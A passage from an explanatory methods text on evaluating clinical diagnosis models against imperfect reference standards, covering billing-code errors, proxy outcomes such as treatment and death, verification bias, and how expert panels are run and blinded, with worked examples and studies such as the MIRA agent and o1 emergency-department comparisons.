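- Label yes = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)
- Model yes = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Apparent sensitivity is the first line divided by the second, and apparent precision is the first divided by the third.

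#### When the errors go together

A model's errors are probably not independent of the coder's when both read the same notes, since both easily find the diseases that the notes name clearly and can repeat the same mistakes.

If the model's true accuracy stays at 0.90 and 0.95 but it flags every patient whom the label flags, including the 14.4 healthy ones, the two overlap on all 34.4 labelled patients. The apparent sensitivity then rises from 54% to 100%, and the apparent precision from 14% to 25%. If the model instead tends to find the patients whom coders miss, the overlap can shrink to 10 patients and the apparent sensitivity to 29%. The same true accuracy can therefore produce any apparent sensitivity from 29% to 100%.

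#### Correcting the score

If researchers know the label's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards. In any group of patients, the label's positives consist of the true cases it catches and the healthy patients it wrongly marks. Solving for the number of true cases gives:

true cases = (label positives − (1 − specificity) × group size) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It gives (34.4 − 16) ÷ 0.184 = 100 true cases among all 1,000 patients and (18.72 − 2.16) ÷ 0.184 = 90 among the 135 patients the model flagged. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 90 of 100 and the corrected precision is 90 of 135, which are the true values.

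The correction is fragile when the label's sensitivity is this low, because dividing by 0.184 multiplies any error by more than five. If the researcher assumes that the label's specificity is 0.98 when it is really 0.984, the formula gives 80 true cases overall and 89 among the flagged patients, for an impossible sensitivity of 111%. Assuming 0.99 instead gives 71%, which is just as wrong but looks plausible. Guo and colleagues' specificities had a standard deviation of 0.026, so an error of this size is likely if a researcher borrows the figure from another hospital or disease.

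The second calculation also depends on conditional independence, since it applies the label's overall error rates to the patients the model flagged. If the model and the label share errors, those rates are wrong for that group. In the case where the model flags everyone the label flags, the formula gives 175 true cases among 135 patients.

### An agent and its physician rivals, scored against codes

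Codes can be a much better reference if researchers choose the patients carefully. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV to test an AI agent called MIRA in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature*. MIRA ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests and examinations, and names a diagnosis. The simulated patient answers from the real patient's recorded history, and the test results come from the database. A second language model then judged whether MIRA's diagnosis matched the discharge code.

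MIRA was right in 88.9% of 574 cases covering eight diseases. Accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia, with urinary tract infections at 77.6%.

Ferber and colleagues included a hospital stay only if the main billing code matched the diagnosis in the discharge letter and the emergency department had recorded a corresponding diagnosis. Two physicians then reviewed 600 such cases and removed 26 that lacked essential information, such as a chest image for pneumonia. Another physician checked 90 cases against the full data and confirmed every diagnosis.

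This selection removes many coding errors, but it also removes patients whose disease the emergency doctors initially missed, and these patients may be the hardest to diagnose. Because every patient had one of the eight diseases, the score does not measure how often MIRA would diagnose, say, appendicitis in someone with harmless stomach pain.

Four board-certified physicians from a German university hospital worked through 311 of the cases, about a quarter each, with the same simulated patients and tests. They scored 78.1%, and MIRA scored 87.8% on the same cases. A second group of six physicians, most of them still in training, scored 71.1%.

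#### What a physician's "error" means here

When a physician disagrees with the code, the physician may have missed the disease, but the code may also be wrong. The physician may also have named a second disease that the patient really had, or the decisive clue may never have entered the record. Ferber and colleagues caution that some of the context at presentation can remain undocumented, so a comparison with a single label can misrepresent diagnostic performance. They added the physicians for this reason.

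Comparing MIRA with physicians helps because a wrong code will often count against both. MIRA matched the code in 273 cases and the physicians in 243, a gap of 30. Wrong codes alone could explain this gap only if at least 30 of the 311 patients, or about 10%, had a wrong code that MIRA reproduced while the physician gave the correct diagnosis. A reviewer found no errors in 90 checked cases, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The reviewer was confirming a recorded diagnosis rather than making one independently, which makes agreement more likely, but wrong codes still seem unlikely to account for most of the gap.

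The information each side gathered may better explain the gap in accuracy. MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests in the patients' records, and the board-certified physicians ordered 28%. The gap was widest for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%), which doctors diagnose partly from blood enzymes. Some of the physicians' errors may therefore have happened because they didn't order enough tests in a simulation where they had to tick each blood test separately. The emergency doctors who treated these patients had recorded a matching diagnosis in every case, but only because Ferber and colleagues had selected the cases that way.

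### Lists of what a drug can treat

Billing codes and blood tests help identify a patient's diseases. To infer why a doctor prescribed a drug, researchers sometimes use a drug-indication list such as MEDI, which pairs medications with the conditions they can treat. A program looks up the drug, compares the listed conditions with the patient's billing codes, and takes any match as the reason for the prescription.

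This works for metformin in the 74-year-old, whose only matching code is type 2 diabetes, but not for metoprolol. Metoprolol's official US labelling covers high blood pressure but not atrial fibrillation, although doctors commonly prescribe it for both. Suppose doctors prescribed metoprolol to 60 patients for atrial fibrillation and to 40 for high blood pressure, and all 100 have codes for both conditions.

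| List | What counts as correct | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that always answers "high blood pressure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled uses only | High blood pressure | 40% | 100% |
| Labelled and common unlabelled uses | Either condition | 100% | 100% |
| The doctors' actual reasons | The true reason | 100% | 40% |

The worse model scores higher when the short drug list is used, and scores based on the long list don't distinguish the two models. Neither list contains information about the individual patient's prescription.

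Missing codes cause further errors. If a patient takes metoprolol for blood pressure but the coder left out hypertension, the long list matches only atrial fibrillation, so the program records the wrong reason and does not mark it as uncertain. The list for gabapentin includes both seizures and nerve pain after shingles, but the 74-year-old has no code for either, so the program finds no reason for the drug.

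Indication lists are more useful for catching implausible answers. If a model predicts that a patient takes metformin for pneumonia, the pair's absence from the list is a good reason to check the prediction. It doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because doctors often prescribe drugs for uses that a list omits.

### Checking a proxy before relying on it

To find out how good a proxy is, researchers need to compare it with patients' charts. They should review random samples of both the patients it marks positive and those it marks negative. Reviewing only the positives lets them estimate the proxy's precision, but not how many cases it misses.

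*Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to validate diagnosis codes. From 4.7 million discharges, the researchers sampled about 200 with a type 2 diabetes code and 200 without one in each of four groups of hospitals. Two reviewers independently checked each patient's laboratory results against standard criteria for diabetes, without knowing whether the stay had the code. A third reviewer settled disagreements.

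| | With the code | Without the code |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges in the region | 918,240 | 3,783,969 |
| Charts in the analysis | 787 | 781 |
| Charts that met the criteria | 749 | 51 |
| Estimated share with diabetes in the region | 94.2% | 6.0% |
| Estimated discharges with diabetes | About 865,000 | About 226,000 |

Each chart without a code represents about 4,800 discharges, and each chart with one only about 1,200. Scaling the samples back up to the region therefore gives a sensitivity of 865,000 out of 1,091,000, or 79%. Calculating it directly from the charts would overstate it, at 749 out of 800, or 94%. The shares in the table are also adjusted for the mix of hospitals and, among uncoded patients, for age and sex, because the uncoded sample was older than uncoded patients in general.

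The chart review probably missed some patients who had diabetes. Of the 38 coded patients who failed the criteria, seven were taking glucose-lowering drugs but had no qualifying laboratory result on file. Counting all seven as correct raises the precision in the sample from 95.2% to 96.1%.

Sampling by site showed that the code's precision was 90.8% in the large teaching hospitals and 98.0% in one of the other groups. A single pooled sample would have hidden this difference. MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital, but researchers could divide its patients by ward, age, and whether the stay used ICD-9 or the newer ICD-10. If codes are less complete for one of these groups, a model will appear less precise there even if it performs equally well.

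Researchers need to review more charts to estimate the sensitivity of codes for rare conditions. Suppose coders record a disease in 1,000 of 100,000 stays, always correctly, and a review of 200 uncoded charts finds two more cases. That 1% rate implies about 990 missed cases and a sensitivity of 50%, but because the review found only two cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 89%. Researchers can narrow the interval by reviewing more of the uncoded patients who have a test result or drug that suggests the disease, as long as they also sample the rest and weight each group by the number of uncoded patients in it.

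The same design can test a rule that infers the reason for a prescription. For each drug, reviewers would check a random sample of prescriptions for which the rule gives a reason and another for which it gives none. They would also need a "cannot tell" option, because the chart may not contain the reason for drugs like this patient's gabapentin.

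## Treatment, follow-up and death as evidence for a diagnosis

If a model predicts pneumonia from a patient's first day of data, researchers can check whether doctors then gave antibiotics, whether the patient got better, whether a later note names pneumonia, and whether the patient died or returned for care. A *proxy outcome* is a later event that researchers would expect if the diagnosis was right. It is evidence for the diagnosis only if it happens more often to patients with the disease than to similar patients without it.

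### Treatment given

Researchers who infer a disease from a treatment must assume that the doctor was treating that disease and had diagnosed it correctly.

The first assumption often fails for drugs with several uses. Even metformin is not a safe sign of diabetes, because it may have been prescribed for severe obesity, an example given in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

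In *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, Gupta, Flanders and colleagues (2024) tested the second assumption on 17,290 patients in 48 Michigan hospitals. All had received antibiotics at the start of their stay and had a discharge code for pneumonia, but 2,079 (12.0%) had fewer than two signs or symptoms of pneumonia, or no evidence of it on chest imaging. Counting only longer courses of antibiotics would remove few of these errors, because 88% of the 2,079 received more than three days. The criteria were not met by 19% of patients with dementia, compared with 11% of the others. A model scored against treatment would therefore get credit for repeating doctors' mistakes more often in patients with dementia.

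The true error rate may be higher than 12%, because a patient can meet such criteria without having pneumonia. According to *Comparing clinical assessments of pneumonia to bronchoalveolar lavage results*, diagnosis from symptoms and chest imaging can have a specificity as low as 55%.

Treatment is therefore good evidence of what doctors believed and weaker evidence of what the patient had. The 74-year-old's apixaban shows that a clinic believed she had atrial fibrillation, but she actually had harmless extra beats. If the question is why a doctor prescribed a drug, the prescription isn't evidence for one answer over another, because it would exist whatever the reason was.

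### Response to treatment

Recovery after treatment supports the diagnosis if the patient would not have recovered without the treatment and the treatment would not have worked equally well for a different disease.

Doctors have long used patients' response to antibiotics to rule out tuberculosis. Common antibiotics barely affect the disease, so when a patient with a lasting cough improves on them, doctors conclude that something else caused it. Divala, Corbett and colleagues (2023), in *Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis*, randomly assigned 1,583 adults in Malawi to one of two antibiotics or to no immediate antibiotic. A week later they asked the patients whether they felt better.

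| Patients who improved | No immediate antibiotic | Azithromycin | Amoxicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuberculosis found | 310 of 392 (79%) | 340 of 383 (89%) | 346 of 387 (89%) |
| Tuberculosis confirmed | 29 of 39 (74%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

Both premises fail here, because most patients without tuberculosis got better with no immediate antibiotic, and most patients with tuberculosis improved after taking drugs that don't treat it. In the two antibiotic groups combined, 89% of patients without tuberculosis improved, as did 83% of those with it. If a patient had a 90% chance of being free of tuberculosis before taking the drug, feeling better raises that chance to only about 91%. The tuberculosis groups are small, and patients knew what they were taking, which may have influenced their answers.

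These people were well enough to stay at home. Seriously ill hospital patients are less likely to recover untreated, but they usually receive several treatments at once. If the 74-year-old also had oxygen and fluids, the remark that she "improved on antibiotics" doesn't show which treatment helped. Her heart rate also doesn't show whether the doctor prescribed metoprolol for atrial fibrillation or for high blood pressure, because the drug slows the heart in either case.

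### A diagnosis recorded later

Doctors know more at discharge than at admission, so researchers often score an early prediction against a later diagnosis. They assume that the later diagnosis is right, that the patient already had the disease when the model made its prediction, and that the model had enough evidence to infer it. *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, which compares emergency doctors' diagnoses with those at discharge, calls the discharge diagnosis an "imperfect reference standard".

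The assumption about evidence often fails. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 242,729 diagnoses billed for emergency visits in MIMIC-IV with the data available when each patient was admitted. The model classified 30.4% as not derivable from those data. Some depended, for example, on culture results that came back later or on scans from another hospital. The share would presumably be higher for diagnoses recorded at the end of the whole stay, since they draw on days of further tests.

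The opposite problem is that the model's input may already contain the diagnosis. Chaturvedi and colleagues wanted to predict type 2 diabetes before its diagnosis, and at first used the date of the first diabetes code as the cutoff. In 2,298 of 5,207 MIMIC-IV patients (44%), that date did not match an explicit mention of diabetes in the notes. If the notes mention diabetes before the code date, a model given everything up to that date can copy the diagnosis from them. Smaller timing errors matter too. Li and colleagues found that laboratory results became readable a median of 1.2 hours after the time recorded for the test, so a cutoff based on that time can give the model results that the doctors did not yet have.

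#### Labels from future notes

One influential way to avoid the coarse timing of billing codes was to extract diagnoses from later notes. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, using MIMIC-III records to study cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). They split each patient's record at a random point and used a language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, to determine first whether each later note contained a confident diagnosis, and then which one. These diagnoses were the labels that a second model had to predict from the earlier notes.

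Clinicians checked a sample of the extracted labels against the source notes and found precision of about 80% or higher for all three conditions. Four annotators also labelled the same eight predictions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.68 when they chose between "incorrect", "correct" and "correct and on time", where "on time" meant that the note seemed to be the first with a definite diagnosis. Merging the two correct categories raised kappa to 0.86, so much of the disagreement was about timing. Eight predictions are too few to estimate either value precisely.

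The clinicians reviewed only diagnoses that the language model had extracted, so nobody measured how many it missed. A patient whose diagnosis was missed is wrongly labelled negative. The clinicians also judged only what was written in the note, not whether its author was right. McInerney and colleagues explicitly assume that the eventual confident diagnosis is correct, while acknowledging that clinicians are sometimes wrong.

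Later researchers have worked on separate parts of the problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues used a language model to find the earliest mention of diabetes and removed the notes that would reveal the diagnosis. They manually checked 150 remaining notes and found one failure in a private hospital's data and none in MIMIC-IV. Li and colleagues' main score counts only the 32.7% of diagnoses that the admission data fully support. Four clinicians re-audited the judgements of whether the data supported each diagnosis, and the ranking of models held under a stricter, human-confirmed standard.

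Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, mostly replaced diagnoses with events that are easier to verify. A language model wrote 6,900 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, from the earlier notes of 702 MIMIC-III admissions, and then answered them from the later notes. It is usually clearer whether a patient had dialysis than whether a diagnosis was right, but researchers can't tell from dialysis alone which disease damaged the kidneys. Turtel and colleagues list labelling errors as a possible limitation and call for more rigorous audits.

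### Death or readmission

Hospitals record deaths and readmissions more reliably than most diagnoses. Researchers who use a death or readmission as evidence for a disease have to assume that the disease caused it and that other diseases would have caused it much less often.

Of the 2,079 patients in Gupta and colleagues' data who did not meet the pneumonia criteria, 69 (3.3%) died and 294 (14.1%) were readmitted within 30 days of discharge. A researcher who counted death or readmission as confirmation of the diagnosis would mark many of the doctors' apparent errors as correct.

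Death rates can also be similar in groups with very different diseases. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied emergency patients with suspected heart problems. Doctors sent some of them for catheterization, which uses a thin tube to examine the heart's arteries, and about a third of those visits led to a stent or bypass surgery. Within 30 days, 5.4% of the catheterized group had died, compared with 4.6% of patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test. The untested patients could die of many other causes, and the stents and surgery presumably saved some lives.

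More specific events are better evidence. Major cardiac events followed 49.7% of the catheterized visits and 12.7% of the untested ones. Schubert and colleagues still call these events an imperfect proxy, because a missed heart problem may not lead to one and other illnesses can cause one.

### When a correct diagnosis prevents the event

Successful treatment can remove the evidence that the diagnosis was right. Suppose 100 patients have a blood clot in the lung. Without treatment, 30% would have a second clot within a month, and treatment cuts this to 5%. Doctors diagnose and treat 80 of them and miss the other 20. Four of the treated patients and six of the untreated ones then have a second clot.

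A model that correctly flags all 100 patients has a precision of 100%. If researchers count a prediction as right only when a second clot follows, its apparent precision is 10%. If the doctors had treated everyone, fewer second clots would have followed, and the apparent precision would have been 5% even though the predictions were just as correct.

In old records, the doctors' diagnoses affected the outcomes. Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions can affect outcomes too, and can even be self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients predicted to die, more of those patients will die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients this way and still rank them well by risk.

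*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes one remedy, which is to predict what would happen under a specified treatment. Randomized trials provide the best data for this. Researchers who use ordinary hospital records have to adjust for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, and many of those reasons were never recorded.

### Who gets the confirming test

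Some diseases have a good confirming test, but doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. This causes verification bias, because the patients who get the test differ from the rest. Most of a model's positive predictions will be checked if they match the doctors' suspicions, but there will often be no test result to support positive predictions for patients the doctors did not suspect.

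Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a lung clot. Doctors suspect a clot in 200 patients and scan only those 200, of whom 70 have one. The other 30 clots are among the 800 patients who are not scanned. Two models each flag 150 patients. Model A flags only patients whom the doctors also suspected, while Model B's 150 include 50 whom the doctors did not suspect.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
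| Flagged and scanned | 150, of whom 60 have a clot | 100, of whom 50 have a clot |
| Flagged but not scanned | 0 | 50, of whom 25 have a clot |
| True sensitivity | 60% (60 of 100) | 75% (75 of 100) |
| Sensitivity among scanned patients | 86% (60 of 70) | 71% (50 of 70) |
| True precision | 40% (60 of 150) | 50% (75 of 150) |
| Precision if unscanned patients count as clot-free | 40% (60 of 150) | 33% (50 of 150) |

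Model B is better on both measures, but the available scans make it look worse. Its most useful predictions, those of the 25 clots that doctors missed, are either left out of the calculation or counted as errors. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) points out that researchers often label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group of patients less than another at the same level of risk, the labels will be less accurate for the group tested less.

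Some studies use follow-up for patients who don't have the confirming test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the confirming X-ray of their arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no signs of a clot during follow-up. This is better than leaving those patients out, but a small clot that dissolved by itself would count as no clot.

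Schubert and colleagues found a severe case of this problem in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), or tracings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained three models on catheterized patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance level. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major cardiac events among untested patients.

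A likely explanation is that doctors catheterize patients with normal ECGs mostly when something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs would then be unusually likely to be ill, so the models may have learned to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. The change of outcome might also explain part of the drop. But the events were predictable, since models trained on types of heart attack, most of which show more clearly on an ECG, scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same events in the same untested patients.

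#### Correcting for missing tests

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, which estimates how many untested patients have the disease from the tested patients who got the same prediction. For Model B, half of the flagged patients with scans have a clot, so the method estimates that 25 of the 50 without scans do too, which happens to be correct. But 20 of the 100 scanned patients whom Model B did not flag also have a clot, so the method estimates 150 clots among the 750 unflagged patients without scans, when there are only five. The corrected sensitivity is 31%, much further from the true 75% than the uncorrected 71%.

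The correction fails because it assumes that, among patients with the same model answer, the scanned and unscanned are equally likely to have a clot, when doctors chose whom to scan using symptoms that the method ignores. In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, weighting patients by their true chance of being tested fixed the problem, but weighting them by the model's input alone did not. Researchers rarely know that true chance. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, identifies another weakness when a test misses few cases.

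*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes a safer approach, which is to add randomness to the alerts that influence which tests doctors order and then weight the results accordingly. In simulations, this recovered the models' true performance. Researchers can't go back and scan the patients in MIMIC-IV, but they can report results separately for tested and untested patients.

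### What MIMIC-IV records after discharge

MIMIC-IV's clinical data come from one hospital's systems, so if the 74-year-old goes home and another hospital admits her a week later with a lung clot, the database will not show it. It also lacks most of her family doctor's care. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite an estimate that 84.5% of MIMIC-IV patient records cover a single visit, so most patients have no later stay to examine. Someone who never returned may have recovered, moved away or gone to another hospital. Gupta and colleagues telephoned patients 30 days after discharge to catch events like these, which researchers can't do with de-identified patients.

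Deaths are better covered because the database also links patients to state death records. Johnson and colleagues report that adding these in version 2.0 raised the number of intensive care patients with a known date of death from 8,223, based on hospital records alone, to 23,844.

The dates of death stop one year after a patient's last discharge. An empty field usually means the patient survived that year, but it could also mean neither source recorded the death. The state source is the Massachusetts registry, according to MIMIC's *patients table* page, so a death in another state could be missing. The table also doesn't include the cause of death.

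Because the year runs from the *last* discharge, patients who return have longer follow-up. If a patient leaves hospital in January 2150 and again in January 2153 (the years are shifted for privacy), the database can include a death up to January 2154, four years after the first stay. For a patient with one stay, it covers deaths for only a year after discharge. Researchers who count any recorded death are therefore more likely to find one after the first patient's initial stay, simply because the follow-up is longer. Counting only deaths within one year of the stay in question gives every patient the same window.

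## Expert review: who decides, what they see and what they are asked

When codes, drug lists and later events leave a diagnosis uncertain, researchers can ask clinicians to read the chart. A clinician can weigh a remark about a patient's heart rate against ten years of high blood pressure, which a lookup in a drug list can't do. An *expert panel* is two or more clinicians who decide the reference diagnosis from the available patient data. Papers use "expert review" both for this and for a different task, in which clinicians judge whether the model's answer is acceptable.

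### Writing a diagnosis or rating one

Suppose 100 patients take metoprolol and have codes for both atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure. In 60 charts, the notes make the reason for the drug clear, and the model gives that reason in 54 of them. In the other 40, either reason would fit. A clinician who names a reason without seeing the model's answer will agree with the model in about half of those 40, so the model scores about 74%. If the same clinician sees the model's answer and is asked only whether it is acceptable, all 40 may pass, and the model would score 94%. Neither score measures how often the model found the prescribing doctor's actual reason in the 40 unclear charts.

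Asking a looser question can raise a model's score considerably. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 that newer models have long overtaken, on 143 difficult teaching cases. The correct diagnosis came first on the model's list in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%. When the researchers also counted lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis, the figure rose to 97.9%.

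One advantage of rating is that it can credit a correct answer the reviewer would have missed. For example, a reviewer might overlook a line about shingles in an old nursing note and see why it matters only after the model suggests that the patient takes gabapentin for nerve pain.

The suggestion may sway the reviewer, an effect known as *anchoring*. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014), three experts diagnosed 11 patients from a Dutch memory clinic, first using information from the initial visit and then with two years of follow-up added. They rated the influence of the first diagnosis on the second at 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. That first diagnosis was their own, and a machine's may have a stronger or weaker influence.

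Doctors may also defer to a language model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed to a set of patient management cases that Brodeur and colleagues reused. On these cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and doctors without it scored 34%. Xing suggested that the doctors with access may have deferred to the model unconsciously. But they may also have weighed its advice and found it useful, and similar average scores don't show that they gave the same answers as GPT-4.

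Researchers could measure anchoring directly by randomly assigning reviewers to see or not see a model's answers for the same charts, with some answers made wrong on purpose. If 10% of reviewers write "epilepsy" without seeing an answer, and 35% do so when shown "epilepsy" as a wrong answer, the suggestion has swayed 25% of them.

A study can get the benefits of both tasks by having reviewers make their own diagnosis before they judge any others. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, did this with 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Two specialists reviewed each case separately, then met and agreed on a diagnosis before seeing the ward's or the model's. They then accepted or rejected the ward's diagnosis and scored one model's diagnosis from 1 to 5.

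Bassett and colleagues departed from this order for 20 cases in which the models and the panel disagreed most. More senior panels settled these cases after seeing the diagnoses from both the models and the original panels. Bassett and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models together outperformed the original panels. This evidence is weak because seeing those diagnoses could have swayed the senior panels, and cases chosen for extreme disagreement probably include unusually many panel mistakes.

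### How many reviewers, and which ones

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) is the fullest survey of how researchers run panels. It covers 81 studies. Of the 63 that reported panel size, 29 (46%) used two members and 18 (29%) used three. The largest panel had nine. Bertens and colleagues consider three or fewer members a low number, because researchers use panels when the diagnosis is not straightforward.

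Extra reviewers help most when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each reviewer answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients. The table compares two cases. In the first, all mistakes are unrelated. In the second, every reviewer is wrong about the same 10 of every 100 patients, for example because those patients' charts repeat a false diagnosis, and the remaining mistakes are unrelated.

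| | All mistakes unrelated | 10% of charts mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 90% | 87% |
| Majority of five is right | 94% | 89% |
| Two reviewers agree | 68% | 82% |
| Two reviewers are wrong when they agree | 6% | 14% |

When charts are misleading, adding reviewers cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Misleading charts also make two reviewers agree more often, even though the answers they agree on are less reliable.

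Of the 61 studies that reported their reviewers' specialties, 37 used a panel that covered more than one field. If the panel is judging why a drug was prescribed, it might make sense to pair a hospital physician with a pharmacist, who would know the drug's common off-label uses.

Bertens and colleagues recommend that the same people assess every patient, or at least that each panel include the same member or specialty. If the work has to be divided, researchers can measure how much the choice of panel matters. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, split six experts into two panels and gave 20 of the patients to both.

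### Judging alone before discussing

In a meeting, a confident or senior member can win over the others before they have formed a view. If reviewers first record their answers separately, researchers can see how much the discussion changed those answers.

In the memory clinic study, the experts' average agreement on the syndrome, its cause and its course rose from 52% before the meeting to 94% afterwards, but their average confidence stayed at 85%. To make consensus easier, Handels and colleagues also counted a mixed diagnosis of Alzheimer's and vascular disease as a match for either one. A study of metoprolol could raise its agreement in the same way by counting "both reasons" as a match for either reason.

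The 94% is therefore weak evidence of how hard the cases were or how often the panel was right. The figure from before the discussion is more useful, but researchers can't measure it if the panel only meets as a group. In the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, 51 panels decided in a joint meeting and 17 combined individual judgements.

### What to hide from the reviewers

*Blinding* means withholding information that could bias a judgement. Researchers evaluating a predicted diagnosis can withhold several things, each at some cost.

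| Hidden from reviewers | Problem it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | Reviewers adopt it | They may miss a correct idea |
| Whether a person or a model wrote an answer | Prejudice for or against machines | Someone has to rewrite the answers in one style |
| The treating team's diagnosis | Reviewers repeat its mistakes | Someone has to edit the notes, and useful reasoning may be lost |
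| Later events | Hindsight | More of the reference diagnoses may be wrong |

If reviewers use the model's answer to decide the reference diagnosis, the study has *incorporation bias*, because the model is then judged against a diagnosis it helped determine. Bertens and colleagues warn that this leads to overestimates of accuracy. Of the 53 studies that reported on blinding, 21 gave the panel all the test results and 32 withheld at least one. Of those 32, 23 withheld the test under evaluation.

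Some researchers show the panel everything because they fear that withholding information will lead to wrong reference diagnoses. *Hydration Status in Geriatric Patients* (2025) defends this choice for a condition with no reliable gold standard, but concedes that the accuracy figures may partly reflect how each test influenced the experts. The argument for showing everything is stronger for a scan or a blood test than for a language model, because those tests add information about the patient, while a model that has read the same chart as the reviewers usually adds only an interpretation.

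*Staged unblinding* is a compromise in which the panel decides once without the index test and again after seeing it. Researchers can then report both scores and examine every case in which the reviewers changed their minds. Only two of the 81 studies used staged unblinding.

The treating team's diagnosis is harder to hide. Reviewers judging what disease the patient had can work from test results and descriptions of symptoms, without seeing that diagnosis. But the doctor's own notes are the best evidence of why the doctor prescribed a drug, so reviewers judging that need to see them.

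### Disagreements and charts that don't settle the question

Only 29 of the 81 studies (36%) reported how they handled disagreements. Some panels talked until they agreed, and others voted, sought more information or brought in another expert. In one study, the panel's unresolved cases counted as not having the disease.

In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026), two physicians separately scored 240 answers without knowing which system had produced each one. They disagreed on 66 answers (27.5%), and for each of these a third reviewer chose one of the two scores or gave a new one. This avoids the pressure of a meeting, but it meant that one person decided the result for more than a quarter of the answers.

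Some disagreements arise because the chart doesn't contain the answer. Suppose reviewers look at 100 gabapentin prescriptions, and the reason is clear for 70. The model gets 56 of those right, or 80%. If the reviewers have to name a reason for the other 30, they will guess between seizures and nerve pain, and the model will match about half of the guesses. Its score then falls to about 71%, even though the 30 extra comparisons don't measure its accuracy.

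A "cannot tell" option prevents this. Researchers can then report 80% for the prescriptions with a clear reason and state that 30% had none. They need both figures, because a panel that chose "cannot tell" for every difficult case would leave only easy ones in the score. Reviewers can also record how certain they are, which lets researchers give doubtful cases less weight. Reviewers recorded their certainty in 25 of the 58 studies that described their categories.

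### A model and two physicians in a Boston emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues ran the most prominent recent study to use blinded reviewers, with patients from the hospital that MIMIC-IV comes from. They randomly selected 76 people from those whom the emergency department had admitted to a ward or intensive care. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two attending physicians in internal medicine (fully trained specialists) each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the visit, using only text in the record.

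An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which included 79 patients, explains where the reference diagnoses came from. Two other internists each read the entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis, then settled their differences in person. The same two internists later graded every list against these diagnoses.

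They graded the lists on the Bond scale. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 for something very close, 3 for something closely related, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing is close. The main result is the share of lists that scored 4 or 5.

| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | Triage | After the emergency doctor's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
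| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor, these percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 of the 76 patients.

#### How well the graders agreed

The two graders gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists (54%), with a kappa of 0.51, which Brodeur and colleagues call moderate agreement. The graders settled their disagreements by discussion. A 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement in these figures, although both count as correct in the main result, so the graders presumably agreed more often about whether a list was correct.

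Grading therefore takes judgement even with a written reference diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues found the same in Johannesburg, where a second panel re-scored 30 of the models' answers using only the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning. Kappa between the two panels was 0.41 for the diagnosis and 0.15 for the list of alternatives.

#### Whether the blinding held

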